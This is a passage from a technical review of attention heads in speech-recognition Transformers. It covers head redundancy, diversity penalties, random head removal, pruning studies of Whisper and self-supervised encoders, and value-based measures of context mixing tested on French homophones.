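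*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence because it compares heads with each other and includes an untrained baseline. It fits a linear regression that predicts one head's key vectors from another's. The regression explained less than 5% of the variance on average in an untrained Llama-3.1 8B, but more than half of it for about half of all pairs of heads in the trained model. A regression can undo any rotation, so this result doesn't depend on the heads' arbitrary coordinates.

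The researchers also followed OLMo-2, a language model with public checkpoints, through about 4 trillion tokens of training. For each layer, they counted how many directions the heads' projection matrices share, by adding up the ranks of the separate matrices and subtracting the rank of all of them together:

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{rank}(W_K^h) - \text{rank}\big([W_K^1, \dots, W_K^H]\big)$$

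At the first checkpoint, after 100 steps, the overlap was below five directions for keys, queries and values. It then grew fastest for keys, grew more slowly for queries and hardly changed for values. The finished Conformer's diversity losses for these vectors had the same order. So training can produce this order, at least in a text model.

Some of the rise in predictability may come from the input. If the vectors entering a layer vary in only a few directions, one head's keys become predictable from another's even when the two heads' matrices are unrelated. The overlap count avoids this problem because it uses only the matrices, but it depends on the size below which a direction no longer counts towards the rank.

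Researchers could use the same regression on a speech encoder, but they would need a different baseline. When the input varies equally in all directions, a random head explains a share of the variance equal to its number of components divided by the length of the input vector. This share is 3% (128/4,096) for Llama and 12.5% (64/512) for the Conformer. Five random Conformer heads together would explain 62.5%, so a high score with several reference heads would mean much less than in Llama.

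### From one shared pattern to several

Theoretical work suggests that heads can become more alike at first and then diverge. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained Transformers on artificial sequences in which the next token depends on several groups of earlier positions, some more informative than others. At first, all heads focused on the most informative group. Later, different heads specialised in different groups.

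In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) derived such a course mathematically. In their model, each input is a sequence of random noise vectors, one of which also contains a signal, and a single attention layer has to output the vector with the signal. The signal combines several hidden directions. In the simplest case, there are two directions, one that always has the same sign and one whose sign flips at random from one sequence to the next.

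In the first phase, all heads align with the average signal, the constant direction. This takes a number of training examples roughly proportional to the length $D$ of the vectors. In the second phase, the heads diverge along the direction that flips. This takes at least on the order of $D \log D$ examples, because the heads begin almost identical in that direction and small random differences have to grow. In a simulation with vectors of length 10,000, the first phase took about 1 unit of training time and the split began at about 10. If there are more directions, the heads learn them in order from strongest to weakest.

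Redundant heads do harm in this model because it averages the heads' outputs, and softmax forces every head to output something. Suppose that one head puts all its weight on the right vector and a second spreads its weight evenly over ten. The right vector then gets only 55% of the combined weight. Sagitova and colleagues therefore also tested softmax-1, a variant that adds a constant to the denominator:

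$$\alpha_j = v\,\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of position $j$, and $b$ and $v$ are learned numbers. When all the scores are low, the weights are close to zero and the head contributes almost nothing. Letting heads switch off in this way reduced the error when no arrangement of heads could match every possible signal. A fixed scaling factor for each head couldn't do the same, since a head may be useful for one sequence and not for the next.

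If a speech encoder developed in these phases, its heads would become more similar and then less similar, and a single measurement at the end of training couldn't detect either change. The nearly identical heads in the Conformer's last layer might never have left the first phase, though no published measurement tests this. The theory also uses a much simpler model than a real recogniser, with one layer, no output projection and no residual connection. Sagitova and colleagues point out that redundant heads are harmless in a related model of a different task.

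Layers may also differ in when their heads specialise. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) compared the weight matrices of individual heads in the language model Pythia-1.4B with patterns predicted from the leading terms of the gradient. The heads in layer 13 of 24 became different from each other sooner than those in layers 2 and 24.

### Similar gradients as a possible cause

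All heads in a Transformer layer have the same design, receive the same input, and are trained to reduce the same error. Only their random starting values set them apart. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* suggests that updates computed from a shared input may align the heads' matrices, but it does not establish the mechanism.

Audhkhasi and colleagues computed the gradient for each head's query matrix, which determines how training would change that matrix. They then measured how similar these gradients were between heads, using the mean squared cosine. They compared three Conformers trained with different weights $\lambda$ on a penalty for similar query vectors.

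| Weight of the penalty ($\lambda$) | Gradient similarity, easier development set | Gradient similarity, harder development set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| 1.0 | 0.015 | 0.017 |

Less similar heads had less similar gradients. The change was small, since a fall from 0.021 to 0.015 corresponds to a typical cosine falling from roughly 0.15 to 0.13. The weakest penalty produced most of the change, and making it a thousand times stronger added little.

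The experiment can't show that similar gradients make heads alike, because it changed the heads and observed the gradients. There is also a mathematical reason to expect the result. The gradient of a head's query matrix is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_Q} = \sum_t x_t^\top g_t, \qquad g_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt d} \sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{tj}}\, k_j$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $s_{tj}$ is the score that frame $t$ gives to frame $j$. Each $g_t$ is a combination of the head's own keys. If two heads have keys in perpendicular directions, the cosine between their query gradients is zero, whatever the training data demand of them. Anything that changes the keys can therefore change the similarity of the gradients. The cosine also depends on each head's arbitrary coordinates, because rotating a head's queries and keys together rotates the gradient too.

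Similar gradients could be a cause of similarity between heads, a result of it, or both. A causal test would have to alter the gradients, for example by removing the part all heads share, and then check whether the heads develop differently. It would also need measurements from early in training.

In *Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game*, Chakrabarti and Balachundar (2026) propose that redundancy persists because the usual training loss does not penalize it. They treat the heads as players in a game and prove, under assumptions about the loss, that the possible waste grows with a measure of coupling between heads. For each pair of heads, the measure is the cosine between their blocks of the output projection times the cosine between their gradients. The theory explains why training might fail to remove duplicate heads, but not why they arise.

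Chakrabarti and Balachundar tested a penalty based on this theory by fine-tuning the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. Scores on benchmarks for false statements improved by about 8% on average, and scores on knowledge tests stayed about the same. Coupling between heads rose within groups that a clustering method had identified and stayed about the same on average between groups, so the heads didn't simply become more independent. Because the method groups heads by their coupling, it may have produced some of the contrast between these two results.

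### Penalising similar heads

Audhkhasi and colleagues trained their Conformer with the diversity loss added to the ordinary recognition loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recognition}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{diversity}}$$

They trained separate models with penalties on the attention weights and on each of the four kinds of vector. The similarity scores below are for the easier development set, and the WERs are for the harder development and test sets.

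| What the penalty applies to | Diversity loss without and with the penalty | WER, harder development set | WER, harder test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| Attention weights | 6.37 → 0.41 | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Context vectors | 0.19 → 0.04 | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Queries | 0.53 → 0.02 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Keys | 0.57 → 0.00 | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Value vectors | 0.13 → 0.01 | 4.9% | 5.0% |

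The paper's headline improvement of 6% is the relative fall in WER from 5.1% to 4.8% on the harder development set. Audhkhasi and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on the development sets, so the test sets are a fairer guide, and the best result on the harder test set was a fall from 5.2% to 5.0%. On the easier sets, WER changed by at most 0.1 points in either direction. The paper reports no repeated runs, so it's unclear how much of these differences is due to chance. Still, all five penalties lowered WER on both harder sets, and so did a penalty on the context vectors of the stronger Conformer with relative position encoding (4.3% to 4.2% and 4.6% to 4.4%).

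The gain probably does not come from heads doing more varied work. A model can satisfy the penalty on value vectors without changing what its heads do, because the coordinates of those vectors are arbitrary. Yet this penalty did as well as any other on the harder test set. The penalties may help by making training harder in some general way, as other forms of regularisation do.

The penalty on attention weights is different because the model can't satisfy it by changing coordinates. It lowered the typical cosine between two heads' weights from 0.65 to about 0.17. Audhkhasi and colleagues conclude that the heads now focus on different frames, though part of the drop could come from each head concentrating on fewer frames. The attention maps changed greatly either way, while the WER changed by at most 0.3 points. This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models, which made nearly the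 same predictions with very different weights. The result shows that the heads can divide their attention in very different ways with little effect on transcription accuracy, but not that either Conformer's maps misrepresent that Conformer.

An earlier speech study, *Orthogonality Constrained Multi-Head Attention For Keyword Spotting* (2019), found a larger benefit on a simpler task. It trained a detector for a spoken keyword with penalties on similar attention scores and similar context vectors in different heads, and a third term that made each head's output more consistent across recordings of the keyword. At one false alarm an hour, the share of keywords that the detector missed fell from 5.22% to 3.91%. With the same penalties but no selective scheme, it was 5.50%, so the benefit depended on that scheme. The similarity between heads also fell during training, but the penalties were meant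 to reduce it, so this result doesn't show how heads develop without them.

Audhkhasi and colleagues also tried to make heads diverse by design, either by giving some heads narrower windows of audio than others or by combining four ordinary heads with four that use FAVOR attention, a faster approximation of softmax attention. None of the mixtures clearly improved WER over the full-context model. The best mixture, which used FAVOR attention, matched that model on three of the four sets and was 0.1 points better on the fourth. The researchers conclude that mixing attention types isn't enough to make heads diverse, but they report only WER for these models. The heads may well have become diverse without improving recognition.

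### Removing heads at random during training

Zhang and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh noticed that many heads in trained recognisers attend almost only to their own frame. In *Stochastic Attention Head Removal* (2021), they asked whether a model needs these heads. They removed 12 of the encoder's 48 heads and trained the smaller model from scratch on the Wall Street Journal corpus of read news. The character error rate on the test set stayed at 3.5%. Removing only the four heads in the top layer lowered it to 3.4%.

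Searching for the best set of heads this way would take a separate training run for each candidate, so Zhang and colleagues removed heads at random instead. For each training example, they dropped each head in the encoder and decoder with probability $q$ and multiplied the outputs of the remaining heads by $1/(1-q)$. With $q = 0.2$, a head is present 80% of the time and its output is then multiplied by 1.25, so its average contribution is unchanged. After training, the model uses all its heads without this scaling.

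The table gives test results as character error rates for WSJ (Wall Street Journal) and AISHELL, a corpus of read Mandarin, and as word error rates for the others.

| Corpus | Model | All heads present in training | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ | Transformer | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Switchboard, telephone speech (average of three runs) | Transformer | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Callhome, telephone speech (same models) | Transformer | 18.1% | 17.0% |
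| Switchboard, with extra data and a language model | Conformer | 6.9% | 6.7% (average of five runs) |
| Callhome (same models) | Conformer | 14.0% | 13.7% (average of five runs) |
| AISHELL | Transformer | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| AISHELL | Conformer | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| AMI, recorded meetings | Transformer | 25.8% | 24.6% |
| AMI | Conformer | 25.8% | 24.2% |

This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the diversity penalty, because the method helped on several corpora and Zhang and colleagues repeated some of the training runs. On Callhome, the three baseline Transformers had error rates of 17.9% to 18.2%, and the three trained with random removal had error rates of 16.8% to 17.2%. The Conformer comparison is weaker because it compares five runs with removal to a single baseline run. Zhang and colleagues also report identical baseline results for the two AMI models on both the development and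 test sets, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

Zhang and colleagues found that randomly removing heads during training made the attention weights of the encoder's heads more alike in a Conformer trained on Switchboard. They argue that a model can't rely on any one head if that head may be absent, so every head has to learn the most important patterns. On this view, the baseline's heads differed partly because some of them had learned nothing essential.

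The diversity penalty and random removal both lowered error rates, but they changed the similarity of attention weights in opposite directions. The experiments used different models and corpora, and both methods change more than similarity. Still, the results make it unlikely that similar attention weights are harmful in themselves. Similar heads can waste capacity, but they can also serve as backups that make a recogniser more robust.

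## What happens when heads are removed or share attention weights?

A speech model can often lose half of its attention heads without performing worse, but the choice of heads matters. Removing one particular head from a small Whisper encoder cut a classifier's accuracy at identifying parts of syllables from 91% to 45%. Similarity between two heads doesn't show whether either is redundant, because heads with the same attention weights can extract different information, and a head unlike any other can be useless. Some speech models also work well when layers share their attention weights or use simpler ones, as long as each layer keeps its own value vectors.

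### How pruning works

Researchers call the removal of heads pruning. They give each head a mask $m_h$, which is 1 if the head stays and 0 if it goes, and then measure how much the model's error changes:

$$z_i = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} m_h \sum_{j=1}^{T} \alpha_{ij}^{h}\, v_j^{h}\, W_O^{h}$$

A mask of 0 removes both the head's attention weights and its value vectors. Other interventions change only the weights. The table compares them for the three-frame head whose context vector was $(0.845, 0.579)$.

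| Intervention | Weights on frames 1, 2 and 3 | Context vector | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | (0.845, 0.579) | – |
| Remove the head | None | (0, 0) | 1.02 |
| Equal weights | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | (1, 1) | 0.45 |
| All weight on the frame itself | 0, 1, 0 | (0, 2) | 1.65 |

Equal weights change this output less than half as much as removal does. A model may therefore need a head even if the head's exact weights matter little.

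A zero output can also harm the model's performance because later layers never received one in training. Kadem and Zheng describe a partial remedy called mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a dataset.

The decoder of Whisper large-v3 has 32 layers with 20 self-attention heads each, so testing every head individually takes 640 evaluations, and testing every pair takes 204,480. Researchers therefore often score the heads first and remove those with the lowest scores. *Compressing Transformer-Based Self-Supervised Models for Speech Processing* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared two scores. One adds up the absolute values in a head's query, key and value matrices. The other, which worked better, multiplies the head's context vectors by the gradient of the loss with respect to them.

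The reason for using this product is that it estimates the effect of the mask. If $y_i^h$ is the head's context vector at frame $i$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_h} = \sum_{i} y_i^{h} \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i^{h}}$$

This is how fast the loss $L$ changes as the mask moves away from 1. Lin and colleagues' score takes absolute values so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. It is only an estimate, because it extrapolates from a tiny change to complete removal and assumes that all the other heads stay in place.

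Removing a head without retraining measures how much the trained model depends on that head. If researchers retrain the model after pruning, they instead test whether a model with fewer heads can learn to perform the task.

Two studies of text models established the method in 2019. Michel and colleagues masked BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little. Voita and colleagues learned the masks during training, with a penalty for using more heads. Kadem and Zheng summarise both studies as showing that most heads could be removed without a catastrophic loss of performance.

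### Diagonal, vertical and global heads

*Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers* (Yang, Liu and Lee, 2020) sorts the heads of speech encoders by the shape of their attention maps. In a diagonal head, each frame attends to frames near it in time. In a vertical head, all frames attend to the same few positions, which appear as vertical lines on the map. A global head spreads its weight widely. The 12-layer encoders had learned to reconstruct masked stretches of spectrograms, using 360 hours of LibriSpeech audio without transcripts.

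Each head received three scores, averaged over many recordings:

$$G = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} \text{Ent}(\alpha_i), \qquad V = -\,\text{Ent}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\alpha_i\Big), \qquad D = -\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{i,j} |i-j|\,\alpha_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is frame $i$'s row of attention weights, and Ent is the entropy, which is zero when one position has all the weight and highest when all positions have equal weight. $G$ is therefore high for global heads, $V$ for heads whose frames agree on a few positions, and $D$ for heads that attend to nearby frames. Yang and colleagues ranked all heads by each score and assigned each head to the type for which it ranked highest.

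Yang and colleagues then removed heads in order of each score, starting with the highest. Removing the 24 most diagonal heads sharply worsened spectrogram reconstruction, phoneme classification and speaker recognition. Vertical heads mattered mainly for recognising the speaker, and global heads mattered least. Removing vertical or global heads even improved phoneme classification. Overall, they could remove more than half of the heads without a loss in performance.

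They also tried removing heads in order of their largest attention weight, starting with the lowest. This hurt speaker recognition more than starting with the most global heads. Some heads without any large weight mattered because they consistently gave little weight to certain sounds, such as silence, while some heads with large weights had no recognisable function. So a large weight doesn't show that a head is important.

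Gopinath and Rodriguez (2024), in *Probing self-attention in self-supervised speech models for cross-linguistic differences*, repeated the experiment with a much smaller encoder of three layers with 12 heads each. They used a published version trained on English and trained their own on Turkish, where vowels in a suffix have to match vowels earlier in the word. Diagonal heads mattered most in both languages, although such long-distance patterns might have made global heads more important in Turkish.

 

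With all heads masked, the English model still classified about 39% of frames correctly, compared with 71% when intact. Masking only the diagonal heads reduced accuracy to far below 39%. The vertical and global heads helped slightly in the intact model but reduced accuracy once the diagonal heads were masked. The numbers for Turkish are less reliable because the phoneme labels were noisy.

### Are near-diagonal heads redundant?

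Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *When Can Self-Attention Be Replaced by Feed Forward Layers?* (2020). They replaced self-attention in the upper encoder layers of speech recognisers with feed-forward layers, which process each frame separately. On the Wall Street Journal and Switchboard corpora, the recognisers performed as well as before or slightly better.

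A follow-up, *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers* (2020), explains why. Each layer combines frames that already contain context from the layer below, so each frame covers a longer span of sound in higher layers. Speech sounds are short and arrive in order, so once a frame contains enough context, the upper layers gain little from attending to distant frames. Their attention maps become nearly diagonal, and a feed-forward layer can then replace self-attention.

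The two results are compatible, partly because "diagonal" covers different patterns. None of the encoders in the study by Yang and colleagues had a head focused sharply on the main diagonal. Their focused diagonal heads attended to frames slightly earlier or later, and so moved information between frames, which a feed-forward layer can't do. The encoders had to fill in masked frames, and the offset was larger in those trained with longer masks.

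Yang and colleagues removed whole heads, including their value vectors, whereas Zhang and colleagues replaced heads with new trainable layers, so the recogniser could still transform each frame. The second experiment shows that the upper layers don't need attention weights, but it doesn't show that they can do without the rest of the head.

Lin and colleagues pruned heads from a 12-layer encoder that had learned from 960 hours of LibriSpeech without transcripts, and trained it for another 25,000 steps after each removal. With a third of its heads left, the encoder still recognised phones and speakers as well as the full model, and it did better at some earlier stages of pruning. Retraining made the less diagonal of the remaining heads more diagonal. This suggests that the model needs diagonal attention, and that other heads can learn to supply it.

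Lin and colleagues call the unpruned model's average diagonality score of 0.64 high, but a head that spreads its weight evenly over a long recording scores about 0.56 on their scale. The average is therefore weak evidence of how many heads were strongly diagonal, though the rise during pruning is still informative.

### Removing single heads from Whisper's encoder

Shams, Gessinger and Carson-Berndsen (2024), in *Uncovering Syllable Constituents in the Self-Attention-Based Speech Representations of Whisper*, removed one head at a time from two small Whisper models, one multilingual and one English-only, by setting all of the head's parameters to zero. Each model's encoder has six layers of eight heads. Before removing any heads, they trained a probe on each layer's output to tell whether a sound belonged to the onset, nucleus or coda of a syllable (the "c", "a" and "t" of "cat"). They tested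 the probe again after each removal, without retraining.

In the five upper layers, removing any single head lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. In the first layer, the loss depended strongly on the type of head. "Temporal" heads attend to the current frame and its neighbours, "phone-based" heads attend selectively to particular frames, and each model had one hybrid head.

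| First-layer head removed | Probe accuracy, multilingual model | Probe accuracy, English-only model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| One phone-based head | 83.0–87.4% | 82.1–89.1% |
| One temporal head | 65.2–72.0% | 65.9–71.9% |
| The hybrid head | 45.2% | 53.9% |

These results agree with the earlier finding that diagonal attention matters most. Shams and colleagues also report correlations of about −0.97 between a head's diagonality and the accuracy after its removal. But these leave out the hybrid head, whose removal did the most damage in both models. Including it weakens the correlations to −0.41 and −0.66, each based on only eight heads.

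The probe was trained on the intact model's vectors, so a loss of accuracy doesn't prove that the information disappeared. Removing the head may have shifted the vectors in a way that made the probe stop working. The study also didn't measure word error rate, and a small change in an upper layer could still affect the transcript.

### Heads behind Whisper's invented text

Whisper often writes words when nobody is speaking. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) tested whether particular decoder heads are responsible. They ran Whisper large-v3 on 8,732 short recordings of urban sounds and counted any non-empty transcript as a hallucination. The model hallucinated on 99.97% of the recordings, and more than half of the transcripts consisted of the word "so". They then masked the decoder's self-attention heads by number, first singly and then in combination.

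| Heads masked | Hallucination rate | WER, easier LibriSpeech test set | WER, harder test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% | 5.48% |
| 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% | 6.07% |
| 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% | 4.66% |
| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that 3 of the 20 heads account for over 75% of the hallucinations. But the decoder has 20 heads in each of its 32 layers, and their later fine-tuning covers heads 1, 6 and 11 in every layer. If the masks also covered every layer, the three heads are actually 96 of 640. The numbering within a layer is also arbitrary, because swapping two heads, together with their blocks of the output projection, doesn't change the model's computation. Head 1 in one layer therefore has no special connection to head 1 in the next, so the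 experiment would be comparing largely arbitrary groups of 32 heads.

An even weaker claim is that the 12 head numbers whose removal raised the hallucination rate are robust to noise. The model already hallucinated on 99.97% of the recordings, so removing heads could make it worse on only about three.

The combinations are more informative because they show that a head's effect depends on which other heads are masked. Masking head 11 along with head 1 raised the hallucination rate, but masking it along with heads 1 and 6 halved the rate and lowered WER on the easier test set from 5.70% to 3.57%. No fixed importance score for head 11 could predict both changes in the hallucination rate.

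Fine-tuning worked better than masking. Wang and colleagues trained only the heads numbered 1, 6 and 11 on recordings without speech, paired with empty transcripts. After five passes through the data, the hallucination rate was 15.51%, with WERs of 2.19% and 4.13%. Training the whole decoder this way for three passes almost eliminated hallucinations but raised WER to 100%. The comparison shows the benefit of changing fewer parameters, but a control that trained heads with three other numbers would be needed to show that these heads are special.

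Calm-Whisper's LibriSpeech scores may also miss some of the damage, because a model can score well on LibriSpeech and still miss real speech elsewhere. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) compared five Whisper models on recordings without speech and on short spoken phrases like those Whisper tends to invent. Models that wrote less when there was no speech generally also missed more real speech. One fine-tuned model matched large-v3 on LibriSpeech, with a WER of 3.5%, but recovered only 31.3% of the spoken phrases, while large-v3 recovered 69.8%. Zolkepli argues that training on empty transcripts teaches a model to suppress text without teaching it to recognise when someone is speaking.

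How well a mask appears to work also depends on what counts as a hallucination. On recordings of room tone, large-v3 produced output every time, but Zolkepli found actual words in only 61.9% of cases. If any output counts as a hallucination, a mask that only removed stray punctuation would look like a large success.

### Sharing attention weights between layers

In *Understanding the Role of Self Attention for Efficient Speech Recognition*, Shim, Choi and Sung (2022) let several layers share the same attention weights. They trained 16-layer Conformers on LibriSpeech. In each group of consecutive layers, the first computed the weights and the others reused them with their own value vectors. The reusing layers needed no query or key matrices, so the researchers doubled the width of those layers' value vectors to keep the number of parameters about the same.

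| Layers sharing one set of weights | Different attention maps in the encoder | WER, harder test set | Time to encode 31 seconds | Training time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 8.4% | 22.3 ms | 430 |
| 2 | 32 | 8.2% | 15.1 ms | 338 |
| 4, with 8 heads per layer | 32 | 8.1% | 11.4 ms | 288 |
| 8, with 4 heads per layer | 8 | 8.7% | 9.6 ms | 269 |

Sharing attention weights among four layers nearly halved the encoding time for a long recording and cut training time by a third, without raising the word error rate (WER). The speedup was smaller for short recordings. Five seconds of audio was encoded at 1.25 times the original speed. WER rose only when eight layers shared their weights.

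Variety in attention weights mattered more in the lower layers. When the bottom eight layers shared one set of weights and the upper eight used two, WER on the harder test set was 8.6%. The reverse arrangement gave 8.2%. Shim and colleagues found that the lower layers attend to similar sounds, such as "s" and "z", across the whole recording, while the upper layers attend mostly to nearby frames. A probe's accuracy at identifying phonemes rose from 53.8% before the first layer to 81.7% after the eighth. This fits the Edinburgh result that upper layers depend less on self-attention. Still, reducing the upper layers from four heads to two raised WER from 8.2% to 8.5%, so some variety helps there too.

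The wider value vectors complicate the comparison because they may have made up for losses caused by sharing, much as a merged head needs a larger value map. The models were also trained from scratch, so the results don't show that the layers of an ordinary Conformer have interchangeable attention weights.

A shared map correctly gives the proportions in every layer that uses it, but can't show how the layers' value vectors differ.

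### Simpler weights

Other models do well with attention weights that are less flexible from the start. In *Multiformer*, Sant, Gállego and colleagues (2022) trained speech translation models whose encoder heads could attend only to a window of 64 positions. These models scored 0.03 to 0.11 BLEU points higher than models with full self-attention, which is practically no difference. Combining such heads with others that attend to a compressed version of the whole sequence raised BLEU by up to 0.69 points.

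Sant and colleagues also measured the length of each head's projected output vector. In most layers of the standard model, a few heads contributed most of the total length, while contributions were more even in the mixed models. They conclude that some heads in an ordinary Transformer learn irrelevant information. But they didn't remove those heads, and a small output can still matter if later layers amplify it.

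Wu, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Input-independent Attention Weights Are Expressive Enough*, went further and used attention weights that don't depend on the recording. Their speech encoders did about as well as ordinary ones at classifying phonemes and speakers, and took 20% less time to train and run. They didn't test transcription. Weights that are the same for every recording can't explain why two recordings lead to different outputs, so in such a head the difference has to come from the value vectors.

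### What a removal can show

If removing a head damages the output, the intact model depended on that head in some way. But this doesn't show that the head's attention map explains the output, because removing the head also removes its value vectors. If nothing changes, the head may have contributed nothing, or something else may have compensated. Kadem and Zheng point out that heads interact through the residual connection, and that later parts of a network can make up for a missing head. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, also makes the effect of one head depend on what the others add.

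A model can compensate for removed heads far more if it is retrained. When a retrained encoder works well with a third of its heads, the remaining heads may have learned to do what the others did. The pruned encoder is then a different model, so its success doesn't show that the removed heads' attention maps misrepresented the original. A head that can be replaced can still have contributed to a particular transcript.

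Whether missing heads look redundant also depends on the test. Whisper large-v3-turbo has four decoder layers instead of the 32 in large-v3, so it lacks all the heads in 28 layers. Zolkepli measured a WER of 3.5% on LibriSpeech for both models, which makes the missing layers look redundant. But on recordings in which someone repeats a sound or word a known number of times, the worst 5% of turbo's transcripts contained at least 18 times as many repetitions as the audio. The corresponding figure for large-v3 was 1.

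Researchers can test a head's attention weights separately from its value vectors in a trained model by replacing only the weights with a fixed average over many recordings. Shams and colleagues mention this method, which comes from work on text models, but they set whole heads to zero instead. Using it on the hybrid head in Whisper's first layer would show whether the probe depends on which frames that head attends to or only on the information in its value vectors.

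## Do measures that include value vectors explain speech models better?

In a 2023 test with a known right answer, measures that include value vectors explained speech recognisers better than raw attention weights did. Mohebbi and colleagues used French words that sound the same in the singular and the plural, so a recogniser needs another word in the sentence to spell them correctly. Attention weights averaged over heads were nearly uniform, whereas two value-based measures identified that word. But the test covered only one grammatical phenomenon, and the averaging may have hidden informative heads.

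### French homophones as a known answer

In spoken French, *livre* (book) and *livres* (books) sound alike. To write *Elle a perdu les livres* ("She lost the books"), a recogniser has to take the plural from *les*, which sounds different from the singular *le*. Here *les* is the cue and *livres* is the target. If a model reliably spells the target correctly, it must be using the cue somewhere, so a good explanation of the model should show that use.

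Mohebbi and colleagues searched the French test set of Common Voice, a public speech corpus, for such cases. They kept 1,000 utterances in which all the models transcribed both the cue and the target correctly. A noun agrees with its determiner in 720 of them, a verb agrees with a pronoun in 257, and a verb agrees with a noun phrase in 23.

The experiments used three sizes of Whisper (base, small and medium) and two encoder-only wav2vec 2.0 models. XLSR-53 was pretrained on 56,000 hours of speech in 53 languages, and XLSR-1 on 7,000 hours of French. Both had 24 layers and were fine-tuned with CTC to transcribe French. Copies with random parameters served as controls, since a pattern that also appears in an untrained model can't result from training.

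### Three measures of context mixing

For raw attention, Mohebbi and colleagues averaged the weights over all frames of the two words and over all heads. The norm-based measure averages the length of each head's contribution, so it can't detect when heads cancel each other out.

Value Zeroing removes a word's value vectors and measures what changes. In one layer, the researchers set the value vectors of all the cue's frames to zero in every head, but leave the queries and keys alone, so the attention weights stay the same. They then compute the rest of the layer, including the residual connection and the feed-forward network, and compare each target frame's output $\tilde x_n$ with its new output $\tilde x_n^{\neg j}$:

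$$S_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|} \sum_{n \in \mathcal{I}} \Big(1 - \cos\big(\tilde x_n, \tilde x_n^{\neg j}\big)\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of frames in target word $i$, and $j$ is the cue. For each measure, the researchers scaled the scores of all words in the sentence so that they added up to 1. The cue's share is called its "cue contribution".

The formula printed in the speech study lacks the "1 −", which makes it a cosine similarity. A word that had no effect would then get the highest score. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), in which the same four researchers introduced the method for text, specifies cosine distance, as above. If zeroing each of three words in turn leaves cosine similarities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.99, the middle word gets 83% of the total score using distance but 31%, the lowest share, using similarity. The study's results make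 sense only with distance, so the printed formula is probably a mistake.

Cosine distance also has a weakness, as the three-frame head with the context vector $(0.845, 0.579)$ shows. The table leaves out the output projection, the residual connection and the feed-forward network.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Context vector after zeroing this frame's value | (0.180, 0.579) | (0.845, 0.090) | (0.665, 0.489) |
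| Length of the change | 0.665 | 0.489 | 0.201 |
| Cosine distance | 0.215 | 0.120 | 0.001 |
| Share of total cosine distance | 64% | 36% | 0.2% |

Frame 3 gets almost no credit, although it supplied 19% of the output by the contribution-weight formula. Its value vector points in nearly the same direction as the output, so removing it shortens the output but barely changes its direction. In BERT, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* found the same overall pattern with Euclidean distance, which also reflects changes in length. This suggests that the problem is rare in BERT, but the speech study reports only results for cosine distance.

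Scaling the scores to add up to 1 also hides how much a layer mixes information between frames. The cue can get most of the total score even when attention barely changes the frame.

### Where the cue appeared

In XLSR-53, both value-based measures showed a high cue contribution in the middle layers, especially layers 10, 12 and 15. The untrained copy had uniformly low scores across layers, and XLSR-1 showed the same pattern as XLSR-53.

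In Whisper-medium, by contrast, the encoder scores were close to those of the untrained copy, apart from slight increases in layers 19 to 21 and 23 to 24. The decoder relied strongly on the cue, mainly through self-attention to the written word *les* that it had already produced. Mohebbi and colleagues suggest that the written word is an easier source of the cue than the audio.

Raw attention gave nearly uniform scores and showed neither pattern. The two value-based measures largely agreed, though Value Zeroing gave the cue a larger share in Whisper's decoder. Value Zeroing removes a whole word at once, while the other two measures average over a word's frames. This should favour long words, but determiners are short, so word length probably doesn't explain why Value Zeroing gave them high scores.

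### Checking the measures with probes and silence

If a layer mixes the cue into the target, the target's vectors should contain its grammatical number. Mohebbi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's target vectors to distinguish singular from plural. In the two encoder-only models, accuracy spiked in the middle layers, notably at layer 10, where the cue contribution was also high. In Whisper's encoders, accuracy rose gradually but jumped at layer 20 of the medium model, one of the few layers with a raised cue contribution.

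The classifier's accuracy was close to 100% on Whisper's trained decoders, but also very high on the untrained ones. The classifier could probably recognise the written word itself, since *livres* ends in a plural *s*. The decoder probe's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the decoder used the cue.

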